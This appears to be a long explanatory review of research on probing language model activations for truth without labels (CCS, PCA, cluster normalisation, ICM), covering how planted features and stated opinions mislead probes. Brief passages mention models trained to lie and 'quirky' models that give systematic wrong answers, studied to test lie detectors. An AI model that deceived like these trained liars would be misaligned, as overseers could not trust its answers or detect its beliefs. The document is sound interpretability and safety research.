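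Truth and its rivals fit these assumptions poorly. If people answer 90 per cent of a balanced set of questions correctly, truth and human opinion have a correlation of 0.8, but independent component analysis requires them to be independent. Sparse dictionary learning requires every combination of s concepts to occur, which rules out a truth feature that is active in every text.

Even if the assumptions held, the order of the concepts would still be undetermined. If a method returned exactly two directions, one for truth and one for human opinion, a researcher would need other information to tell which was which. The order wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted a list of the features in a model.

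## Experiments in which the probes followed a planted feature

Researchers rarely know which rival features a model's activations contain on ordinary data. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted their own rival features in the prompts. They knew the planted feature's value for every question, so they could score a probe against both that feature and the correct answers.

The experiments used three language models. T5-11B was one of the six models in the 2022 paper, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it further trained to follow instructions. Chinchilla-70B is a larger model that predicts the next token. Most of the questions came from three of the datasets in the 2022 paper: IMDb film reviews, BoolQ yes-no questions, and DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a short text from two options.

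Each experiment compared a default prompt with a modified one. Farquhar's group trained CCS and PCA probes for each prompt. They also tried k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They ran every method with 50 random seeds. For CCS, the seed changed only the probe's starting weights.

### Random words

On IMDb, the default prompt was a review followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". The modified prompt added a word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Because the word is assigned at random, a probe that sorts the reviews by it will get the sentiment right only about half the time.

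With Chinchilla, all three methods classified sentiment well on the default prompts but scored about 50 per cent on the modified ones. There, PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the extra word instead of by sentiment. A substantial share of the CCS probes did the same, matching the word on 100 per cent of the reviews, presumably by detecting the exclusive-or of the word and the label.

The other CCS probes on IMDb missed the planted word, but apparently they didn't find the sentiment either, since their accuracy on sentiment stayed at chance.

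On DBpedia, the first principal component of Chinchilla's activations corresponded to the right answer and the second to the planted word. PCA and k-means still identified the right answers well, while CCS found the right answer in some runs and the planted word in others.

Results for the other models varied. T5-11B gave results like Chinchilla's on IMDb and BoolQ, though with lower accuracy, and on DBpedia the unsupervised methods did no better than chance. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the planted word. Some CCS probes followed it, but the methods could often still recover the right answers from the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues suspect this is because the model was trained to follow instructions.

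A probe trained with the correct answers did well in every experiment, which suggests that the activations contained information about those answers. However, Farquhar and colleagues measured this probe's accuracy on its own training data. For Chinchilla, the probe had 16,384 weights, one for each entry of both activations, and a probe with that many weights may fit almost any labels. Their PCA plot is better evidence, because it shows the reviews grouped by sentiment within the larger groups for "Banana" and "Shed".

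*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reran the experiment on six other models, with 30 per cent of the reviews set aside for testing. In Mistral-7B, which has about a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, CCS classified sentiment correctly 53 per cent of the time, PCA 51 per cent, and a probe trained with labels 94 per cent. The main result therefore holds up in an independent test, and the unsupervised methods failed even though the information they needed was present.

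### An opinion stated in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues agree that a real dataset is unlikely to contain anything as drastic as "Banana" and "Shed". In their next prompt, they described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. After the review, they added a statement that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. They followed this with the question "What do you think?" and an answer.

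In Chinchilla, a single mention of Alice's view made all three methods follow her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and the CCS runs no longer fell into two groups. This happened at every layer tested. One mention was also enough in T5-11B. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the methods followed her opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times, with lines such as "She says it's clearly positive", and even then the CCS runs were more divided.

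The absurd answers in the 2022 experiments had not misled CCS on UnifiedQA's encoder, but they were the same for every question, so they did not divide the questions into two groups. Alice's opinion did divide them, and in each pair one text agreed with her and the other did not.

The probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. A prompt that expressed her opinion in other words, such as "Alice would happily watch it again", would help test this.

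If everyone in the story copies Alice's answers, the speaker who says "I think it is" should copy them too. A probe that detected which answer the model predicted would come next would therefore also match Alice's answers. That prediction about the text might not be what the model represents as Alice's belief or as the truth about the review.

The rerun found a weaker effect. These are the accuracies on sentiment for Mistral-7B when the prompt included a planted feature:

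| Probe | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with labels | 94 | 85 |
| PCA | 51 | 68 |
| CCS | 53 | 56 |

Most of Mistral's CCS probes scored near chance on sentiment once Alice's opinion was in the prompt, but only a few tracked her opinion instead. So a probe can fail to track the truth without tracking the planted feature. In the other models, Alice's opinion often interfered with the probes, though less than in the original experiment.

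### An opinion the prompt leaves unstated

The next experiment removed the matching words. The prompt showed Alice choosing the topics of three short texts from DBpedia, then gave a fourth text with two options. In the default version, she answered all three examples correctly. In the modified version, the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", and she gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company.

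In each contrast pair, one text ended by reporting that Alice said "Choice 1" about the fourth text, and the other that she said "Choice 2". Her view of that text appeared nowhere else, so to represent it, the model had to work out the text's topic and then apply her rule.

Half of the texts to be classified were about companies and half were about 13 other topics. A probe that followed Alice perfectly would be wrong about every company and right about everything else, so its overall accuracy would be 50 per cent whether or not its answers were reversed. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the other topics to decide whether to reverse a probe's answers. A probe that followed Alice would then score close to zero on companies.

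In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's choice instead of the correct topic for companies. CCS still did well on the other topics, so these probes had not simply failed. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, even for companies. But a plot of the first three principal components showed four clusters, which a method could divide either by the correct choice or by Alice's.

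This result depends heavily on the model. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate on companies with both prompts. With either prompt, T5-11B's CCS probes were right about 60 per cent of the time on the other topics and much more often on companies. Farquhar and colleagues think these probes had mostly learned to recognise companies.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tried three further models and could not reproduce the effect. In Mistral-7B, no CCS probe came close to zero accuracy on companies, and the PCA probe classified all of them correctly. Yet the prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers on companies from 96 to 39 per cent. Mistral could thus apply Alice's rule, at least some of the time, without the probes picking up her choice. The paper gives Mistral's much smaller size as the most likely reason that its results differ from Chinchilla's.

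What counts as truth here also depends on which question the researcher meant to ask. Suppose the fourth text is about a company and Choice 2 is "company", but according to the story, Alice will pick Choice 1. The text that ends with her saying "Choice 1" is then the accurate account of what she said, although she got the topic wrong. A probe that followed Alice may have detected which account was accurate, while one that gave the correct topic detected whether her answer was right. The experiment shows that both features were available to CCS.

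The same researchers also looked for other people's beliefs without planting a character. They wrote statements that implied a political outlook associated with particular mistakes and hoped that CCS would reproduce those mistakes, but the probes were inaccurate and disagreed with each other. This result supports Burns's claim, or at least leaves a gap in the evidence against it, because the claim concerned questions that do not mention anyone's beliefs.

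### Changing the instructions

The last of these experiments planted no rival. It used TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, and asked whether a proposed answer was true or false. Farquhar and colleagues compared three versions of the prompt:

- The default version gave only the question, the proposed answer and the request for a judgement.
- The literal version began with instructions to read the question literally, research the answer carefully and avoid common myths.
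- The professor version gave the same instructions, but as ones that a Professor Smith had received.

The wording of the professor version came from TruthfulQA, where it had improved models' answers. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, were more accurate with either set of instructions than without. The differences were less consistent on T5-FLAN-XXL, and the methods mostly performed at chance on T5-11B.

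The instructions could make a difference even if the methods detect knowledge, contrary to what Farquhar and colleagues argue. Burns and colleagues said from the start that CCS needs the model to evaluate the truth of a text as it processes it, and a warning about myths might cause the model to do so. The default prompt would then give worse results because the activations contained less of the relevant information, not because the search had chosen a different feature.

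A labelled probe can help to separate these explanations, since its accuracy should also rise if the instructions add information. The rerun found TruthfulQA too noisy to support a conclusion, so it also used CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false statements. The average accuracies for Mistral-7B were:

| Probe | Default | Literal | Professor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
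| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The labelled probe did no better with the instructions, so the default activations seem to have contained about as much readable information as the others. The instructions made that information easier for a search without labels to find. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' practical point, because someone who had used only the default prompt would have got the worse probe and would have needed labels, or some other test, to discover that a different wording was better.

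The experiment is evidence that the outcome of training depends on the prompt. It does not show that the default probes had found a particular rival to truth, because they may have mixed truth with several other features or with noise.

### Would keeping the lowest loss have helped?

Farquhar and colleagues report the results of all 50 seeds because they wanted to know how robust the methods were, whereas Burns and colleagues (2022) ran ten and kept only the one with the lowest loss. The share of seeds that followed a planted feature is therefore not the rate at which the Burns procedure would have failed.

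Keeping the run with the lowest loss could not have helped CCS where no run produced a probe that followed the truth. That seems to have been the case for Chinchilla on IMDb, both with random words and with Alice's stated opinion. The choice of run matters when some probes follow the truth and others follow the rival feature, as in the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice.

Suppose that each run is equally likely to produce a probe that follows Alice or one that follows the correct topic. Ten runs will then include at least one probe of each kind about 99.8 per cent of the time. If one kind always has the lower loss, the rule of selecting the lowest-loss probe will yield that kind in all but about one in a thousand batches, whether it follows the correct topic or Alice.

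PCA mostly gave the correct topic, so the correct choice was probably more salient than Alice's. For weights of a given length, a more salient feature tends to have a lower loss, which is some reason to expect the better outcome. The same reasoning suggests that the rule would have helped with the random words on DBpedia.

But the loss also depends on how cleanly a feature separates the pairs. A probe for truth might be almost perfectly confident on 95 per cent of pairs but give both texts a probability of 0.5 on the other 5 per cent, because the model lacks those answers. Its average loss would be about 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. A probe for a weaker planted feature might give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 on every pair, for a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025. Selecting the probe with the lowest loss would then pick out the planted feature, even though truth was more salient on most questions.

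A planted word or opinion is likely to be clean in this way, since the model can read it directly from the prompt. Truth is less clean on harder questions, which are the ones people would want the method for. Comparing the losses of the two groups of probes would show which effect was larger in Chinchilla.

### What a split between seeds shows

In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, the CCS runs used the same activations and the same loss, and differed only in their starting weights. Some runs gave the correct topics and others gave Alice's answers, so a linear probe can represent either set of answers, and training found both. A single failed run would provide little evidence about uniqueness, because the model might be unable to answer the questions, the prompt might lower its accuracy, or training might have stopped too early.

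These candidates were distinct, whereas Roger's many directions may all have given nearly the same answers. A perfect probe for the correct topic would disagree with a perfect probe for Alice's answers about every company, and companies make up half of the data. Sign ambiguity does not explain the split, because the researchers had already fixed the sign on the other topics.

For this model and prompt, the split supports two of the four claims about uniqueness, namely that a linear probe can pick out a rival feature and that training does produce such a probe. A few company texts with correct labels would be enough to tell the candidates apart, so the split does not show that no further test could choose between them. The loss might also separate them if one group of runs had settled on a worse solution than the other.

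These experiments do not establish how often probes follow a feature other than truth in ordinary data. The extra words and Alice's stated opinions had exactly two values, each in half of the texts and unrelated to the right answer. Naturally occurring features that compete with truth, such as the mood of the answers in COPA, are usually less tidy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more realistic problems in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found no technique that reliably did well on all of them.

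Comparing probes trained from different random seeds can warn a researcher that there is more than one candidate direction, and it requires no labels. If 50 probes fall into two groups that disagree on many questions, they cannot all be right. Agreement is less informative, because the probes may all be following the same wrong feature. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, Chinchilla's CCS probes no longer fell into two groups, but their answers matched Alice's opinion.

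## Telling truth from what someone believes

Farquhar and colleagues could recognise Alice's opinion in a probe's answers because they had written it into the prompt. Other points of view, such as common belief and expert opinion, are harder to spot because they agree with the truth on nearly every question a researcher can label. A model may also represent them even when the prompt doesn't mention them. If such a view is also consistent, its verdict switches between the two texts of a contrast pair, just as the truth value does.

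### Common belief and the test of negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". A detector for any of these could score very well on the simple factual statements researchers use to train labelled probes. Researchers can add statements that separate truth from common belief, but they can't do this for every such property. To separate truth from expert opinion, they would need statements that experts get wrong, and nobody is in a position to label those correctly.

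CCS avoids this restriction because it needs no labels. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency cannot isolate truth either, and they support this with an identity from probability theory. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

The identity is correct, but CCS tests something else. The identity concerns a single statement, which either has the combined property or lacks it. CCS applies one probe to two statements, x and its negation, and requires exactly one of them to have the property. Suppose most people think that bats are blind:

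| Property | "Bats can see" | "Bats cannot see" | Exactly one has it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | yes | no | yes |
| Commonly believed | no | yes | yes |
| True and commonly believed | no | no | no |
| True or commonly believed | yes | yes | no |

For a common misconception, a perfect detector of "true and commonly believed" would give both statements a probability of 0, for a loss of 1. The mixed properties therefore fail on every common misconception, although their average loss would stay low if the data contained few of them. Common belief alone passes. Levinstein and Herrmann also mention it, and it supports their argument better than the mixed properties do.

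However, a detector of common belief gets a low loss only on questions where most people have settled on an answer. Hardly anyone believes either that the number of fish in the Atlantic is even or that it is odd, so the detector would reject both statements and get a high loss. Questions like this could show that a probe detects common belief rather than truth, unless the model represents what people would say if they had to choose.

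### Logical checks beyond negation

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a check of all the axioms of probability would rule out some rivals, but they expect it to fall well short of isolating truth. Majority opinion is one rival that such a check can catch. Suppose three people consider two statements, A and B:

| | A | B | A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
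| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B". These three verdicts can't all be correct, so a probe that followed the majority would break the rule for "and".

The check works only because a majority vote gives a yes or no. If a probe instead measured the share of people who agree, it would give 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B, 1/3 for "A and B" and 1 for "A or B". These numbers satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). In general, the share of consistent people who accept a statement obeys all the rules of probability, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group accepts it.

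As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, CCS would tend to turn such shares into near-certain yes or no answers, because the confidence loss rewards extreme probabilities. This may make it easier to use logical checks to distinguish a divided group's opinion from the truth. No logical check can distinguish the truth from the beliefs of one consistent person, or of a group whose members all agree.

### Probes that failed on "not"

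Levinstein and Herrmann also ran experiments, which revealed a cruder failure. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains a small neural network on labelled true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They used activations from LLaMA 30b, a 33-billion-parameter model, and tested each probe on a subject that it had not seen in training. They then tested probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the percentages of correct answers for scientific facts:

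| Layer | Plain facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

For the final column, the training data included the plain versions of the facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did only a little better than chance. Results for statements about companies were similar, with accuracy between 57 and 63 per cent after training on negated facts.

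A probe that did not respond to the word "not" would have got a negated fact wrong whenever it got the plain one right, and would have scored about 18 per cent. The probes in the middle column scored about 40 per cent, so negation affected them somewhat, but not reliably. A probe for common belief would have scored much higher, since people who know that the earth orbits the sun also reject the negated statement. These probes were probably detecting something simpler than truth or common belief, such as whether the words in a sentence usually go together.

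Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The loss was low, but accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent. At the fourth layer from the end, the loss was 0.003 and the accuracy 56.8 per cent. The probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, so it had learned to recognise negation. At the eighth layer from the end, the probe reached a low loss in some other way, with averages of 0.389 and 0.601 and an accuracy of 50.2 per cent.

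Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the activations, which should have kept the probes from detecting negation so easily. But their published figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, whereas the main results of Burns and colleagues come from linear probes. Normalisation leaves differences in the shape of the two clouds of activations, and a hidden layer can use these differences. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the variants they tried.

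Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the language model rather than the probe for failures on negated sentences. They used labelled data to train probes on plain statements about six subjects, then tested the probes on the statements' negations. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six subjects. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions. On the more capable models, linear probes did about as well as neural-network probes.

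Bao and colleagues set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and the test statements contained no new facts. Still, the trend suggests that the failure on "not" was partly a limitation of older models. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three of the subjects.

None of this separates truth from a consistent point of view. Bao and colleagues think their probes likely capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

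### Does a model have a view of its own?

A probe can find a model's own view only if the model has one. Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They point out that an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make a profit, and a model may likewise need to keep track of what is true to predict text well. They consider it largely an empirical question whether models do so.

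They add that an accurate probe need not reveal a belief. Suppose a man's stock tips are always wrong, and his niece forecasts prices by reversing them. Her forecasts come entirely from his tips, but he does not believe her forecasts, since he buys shares according to his own tips. To count as the model's belief, information in the activations must also affect what the model does in the right way.

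In a 2023 online discussion of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader questioned whether their main model, Chinchilla, had any view of its own. Chinchilla is a base model, trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. The reader argued that such a model learns to simulate the people and groups who produce text, so a search for its knowledge can only find simulated speakers. In the reader's view, the closest thing to knowledge would be a pooled human opinion, which the model computes first and then adjusts to suit the speaker. The reader expected to find this pooled opinion about halfway through the layers, and thought that a more settled view might emerge once developers trained the model to act as a consistent assistant.

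Another participant replied with a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children want to eat them, but their father has already eaten them all. Every child believes there are cookies in the kitchen, yet a good model will predict that they find none. To do this, it has to track the facts of the story separately from the characters' beliefs. The participant argued that it is simpler to represent one reality, with each belief or fiction as a small departure from it, than to learn a new reality for every story.

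The reader then withdrew the word "averaged" and agreed that a large enough model could discover facts that no human has written down, but still doubted that a model would store facts in a recognisably different way from shared beliefs, such as Catholic theology or vampire lore. One of the researchers behind the paper said they had chosen Chinchilla for practical reasons and agreed that the lack of assistant models was a significant limitation. He also expected simulated knowledge to appear in assistants.

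Experiments support part of the reply. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Zhu and colleagues on short stories in which a character may hold a false belief. Linear probes could accurately read both what the character believed and what was true in the story. The cookie story has the same structure, and in both, the "truth" is what the narrator establishes. A model could therefore separate characters' beliefs from the facts of the story and still fail to separate human opinion from the facts of the world.

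More recent work suggests that capable models answer as if they had a stable set of beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and found that, for highly capable models, it predicted responses to new prompts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. These results make it more reasonable to look for a model's own view. But a model that always answered as a well-informed typical person would also do well on both tests, so that view might be no different from common belief.

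### Correct answers in Bob's prompts

The "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob, allow a more direct test. Mallen and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses before the experiments. A model might represent each character's answers only in that character's prompts, or it might represent both sets in every prompt. It might also represent one central set of answers in every prompt and adjust them to suit the character, much as the forum reader expected.

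They trained eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. Bob's errors followed simple rules. For instance, he called a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output was correct, and tested them on Bob's. In a harder test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

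Each probe's score is the share of a performance gap that it recovered. A probe scores 0 per cent if it identifies correct answers no better than a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and 100 per cent if it does as well as one trained with correct answers in Alice's prompts.

| Probe on contrast pairs | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, with labels | 89 | 75 |
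| Difference between averages, with labels | 85 | 72 |
| CCS | 66 | 54 |
| PCA | 66 | 54 |

In the harder test, the gap ran from an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.87. The best labelled probe reached 0.79, while CCS and PCA recovered 54 per cent of the gap, which corresponds to about 0.71. Both methods found answers more accurate than Bob's, but they did clearly worse than labelled probes.

Methods that need no labels should have an advantage when the hard questions are available for training, so Mallen and colleagues also trained CCS and PCA on all the questions, with both characters' prompts. The share recovered on Bob's hard questions fell to 15 per cent for CCS and 36 per cent for PCA. One possible reason is that the mixed prompts let the methods pick up the answer the model is about to give instead of the correct answer. The two are the same in Alice's prompts but often differ in Bob's, and both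 satisfy the test of negation.

Varied wording also hurt the unsupervised probes. With Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt format with a mixture of at least ten. The share that CCS recovered in the harder test fell from 67 per cent to slightly below zero, and PCA's share fell from 59 to 6. The best probe trained with labels fell only from 87 to 83. When every prompt ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52 per cent and PCA 64.

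The layer mattered too. Probes on early layers found little, and probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer whichever character the prompt named. In later layers, some probes trained on Alice's prompts gave Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, matching the model's output. To choose a layer without using Bob's prompts, Mallen and colleagues picked the earliest layer where a probe's AUROC on the kind of question used in training was nearly as far above chance as at the best layer.

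Encouragingly, CCS and PCA rarely switched to Bob's answers. Their probes that worked well on Alice's easy questions usually worked well on Bob's hard ones, whereas labelled probes that scored well in Alice's prompts were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods gain nothing directly from doing without labels, but have a useful bias towards answers that do not depend on the character. This is some of the best evidence that CCS has the kind of inductive bias that its loss can't supply.

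The probes may still have found Alice's answers rather than the truth, because Alice was always right. This possibility is harder to dismiss because probes trained to give Bob's answers in his prompts did not simply switch to the model's output in Alice's prompts, which suggests that Bob's answers remained readable there too. If so, both sets of answers were readable in each prompt, and the labels determined which one a probe found. Testing a model in which Alice is sometimes wrong about facts that the base model knows would show whether probes trained on her correct answers also repeat her mistakes.

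Bob's errors may also be easier to detect than real deception. *Did you lie?*, a post about lie detectors, reports that most existing models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. It presents 13 newly trained models with better evidence of such a belief. Every detector that used activations did much worse on these than on models prompted to lie.

### How a truth direction changes with context

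A probe for a model's view of the world should give the same answer about a factual statement whatever text comes before it, unless that text provides relevant evidence. Schouten and colleagues tested this with short arguments. In one, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. The final line is a claim that "December" or "June" is a correct or an incorrect answer.

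A labelled probe trained and tested on Llama-2-7B without premises gave an average probability of 0.50 across all answers. With premises added, the average was 0.78 for answers that the premises supported and 0.24 for answers that they contradicted. When the prompt called the premises incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41, so even rejected premises seemed to shift the probe's output toward the answers they supported.

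The probe also responded to text that should not have mattered. Replacing the premises with random characters typically moved its probabilities about as far as adding the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved them about 90 per cent as far. Training with premises reduced these errors to between 50 and 60 per cent of the effect of the real premises. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by the premises. Such a probe's output is therefore closer to an estimate of how likely a statement is given the preceding text than to a fixed judgment of whether it is true, and some of the variation in that output is error.

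The probes still depended on context after models were trained to follow instructions. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, this training made the probes respond more strongly to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction-trained models are more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when this conflicts with their own evaluation. If so, an assistant may not have a more settled view than a base model.

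The directions seem to affect what the model does next. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of an affirmed premise along a probe's direction towards "false". The probe then gave a lower probability to answers the premise supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and a higher probability to answers it contradicted. The niece's forecasts would fail this kind of test, because changing them would not change what her uncle does. But a direction for "what this text treats as true" would pass the test as easily as one for the model's own view.

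Bao and colleagues found probes to be more stable. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions that followed five worked examples. The probes performed nearly the same when three of the five examples were wrong as when all were right. This need not conflict with the earlier findings, because a context can shift every score without changing their order, which leaves the AUROC the same. Accuracy was still limited. When a probe filtered Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, the share of correct answers rose from 55 to 64 per cent. Based on the published figures, the filter kept about 93 per cent of the correct answers but also about 65 per cent of the wrong ones.

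Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how context changes the direction. For each statement, they told a model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another, then subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. They called the difference a truth vector and computed it with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Across four models, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and much closer in direction in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle stayed about the same or grew again, depending on the dataset, and it never reached zero.

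Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vectors further than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned them 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. Passages that agreed with it turned them anywhere from about 2 degrees more than random text to 10 degrees less.

These angles do not show that a probe's direction would turn by the same amount, because Adarsh and colleagues measured an angle for each statement and then averaged the angles. Suppose every truth vector is the same shared direction plus unrelated noise of equal length. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart, even though the shared direction has not moved. With noise three times as long, the angle is about 84 degrees. The study's vectors also mix truth with the instruction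 to support or refute the statement.

Even a real change in a probe's direction might not matter, since probes with perpendicular directions can give the same answers. It would be more useful to train one probe on statements without context and another on the same statements with context, then apply both to the same new activations. If the probes disagreed on many questions, a researcher would have to specify which context "the" truth direction belongs to.

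## Attempts to narrow the candidates

When another feature is stronger than truth, a search without labels tends to find that feature instead. Since 2024, researchers have tried removing the stronger feature from the activations before the search, requiring more than consistency during the search, and using labels to choose among the results. None of these methods has been reliable so far.

### Normalising within clusters

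*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reran the experiments with planted words and opinions to test a remedy called cluster normalisation. The method sorts the pairs into groups and averages the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately within each group, rather than across all pairs.

To sort the pairs, the method takes the midpoint of each pair's two activations. Anything that flips between the two texts, including truth, should cancel out at the midpoint, while what they share, such as the word "Banana", remains. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar midpoints.

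Suppose this puts the "Banana" reviews in one cluster and the "Shed" reviews in another. The rival that misled the original probes was the exclusive-or of the extra word and the label. Within the "Banana" cluster, it has the same value for every text labelled "positive", so subtracting the average removes it. Truth survives, because some of those texts are true and others false:

| Text in the "Banana" cluster | XOR | XOR minus average | Truth | Truth minus average |
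| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable review, "positive" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unfavourable review, "positive" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Favourable review, "negative" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unfavourable review, "negative" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The same step should remove agreement with Alice's stated opinion, because both texts in a pair contain her opinion and clusters can form around it. These are the accuracies on sentiment for Mistral-7B, first with standard normalisation and then with clusters:

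| Probe | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 51 → 81 | 68 → 69 |
| CCS | 53 → 77 | 56 → 77 |
| Trained with labels, no clusters | 94 | 85 |

With random words, clustering also raised the average over six models at all four layers tested. Against Alice's opinion, it helped CCS a good deal but hardly helped PCA.

Clustering does not remove every competing feature that involves the extra word. For example, one feature could match the right answer on "Banana" reviews and the wrong answer on "Shed" reviews. Within each cluster, it would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as truth does, so clustering would not remove it. A probe that followed it would be right only half the time. *Cluster-norm* acknowledges that mixtures of truth with a shared property remain.

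The method can remove truth if it groups pairs by their right answers. Both texts in a pair contain the whole film review, so the midpoint may well encode whether the review is favourable. In a cluster of only favourable reviews, every "positive" text would be true, and subtracting the average would remove truth along with the rival. The method therefore relies on midpoints that contain no information about knowledge. *Cluster-norm* lists this as a limitation, though one that seems not to matter in practice. Very small clusters carry a similar risk because their pairs can share a right answer by chance. The algorithm allows clusters of five pairs, and with balanced answers, about one in 16 of these would have the same right answer for every pair.

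Common belief is harder to remove as a candidate, because the clusters would have to separate questions most people would answer "Yes" from those they would answer "No", and questions usually differ in more obvious ways, such as their subject. Clustering also did not make the probes less sensitive to instructions in the prompt. In the test with the literal and professor instructions, it changed Mistral's average accuracies by at most one point.

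In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems along with a professor's answer to each. Clustering also failed to improve CCS or PCA appreciably in this test. This may be because Alice always said "positive" or "negative", which splits the reviews into two groups, whereas the professor gave a different number each time.

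### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels instead of a direction. Burns is one of the researchers. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), uses a pretrained model to score how well the labels in a set fit together:

Score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

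The method measures mutual predictability by taking the log probability that the model gives to each label when the prompt contains all the other examples and their labels, then adding up these log probabilities. Labels contradict each other when, for instance, two different answers to the same maths problem are both labelled "true". The constant α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to contradictions.

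Mutual predictability rewards any pattern that the model can pick up from examples. Suppose a set has four claims, and the model gives every label in it the same probability:

| How someone labelled the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.50 | −2.77 |
| By truth | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| By a rival that is easier to recognise | 0.95 | −0.21 |
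| All "true" | 0.99 | −0.04 |

The last labelling has the highest score, which is why the method also counts contradictions. Claims that contradict each other cannot all be true. But a rival with no contradictions, such as the opinions of a character in the prompt, still scores higher than truth in this example.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

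Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels that ICM produced, and compared the results with those of CCS and of training on labels from people or from the benchmark:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
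| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

This result is much better than CCS's, but the methods differ in more than their criteria. CCS trains a linear probe, while the results in the other two columns come from fine-tuning the model itself.

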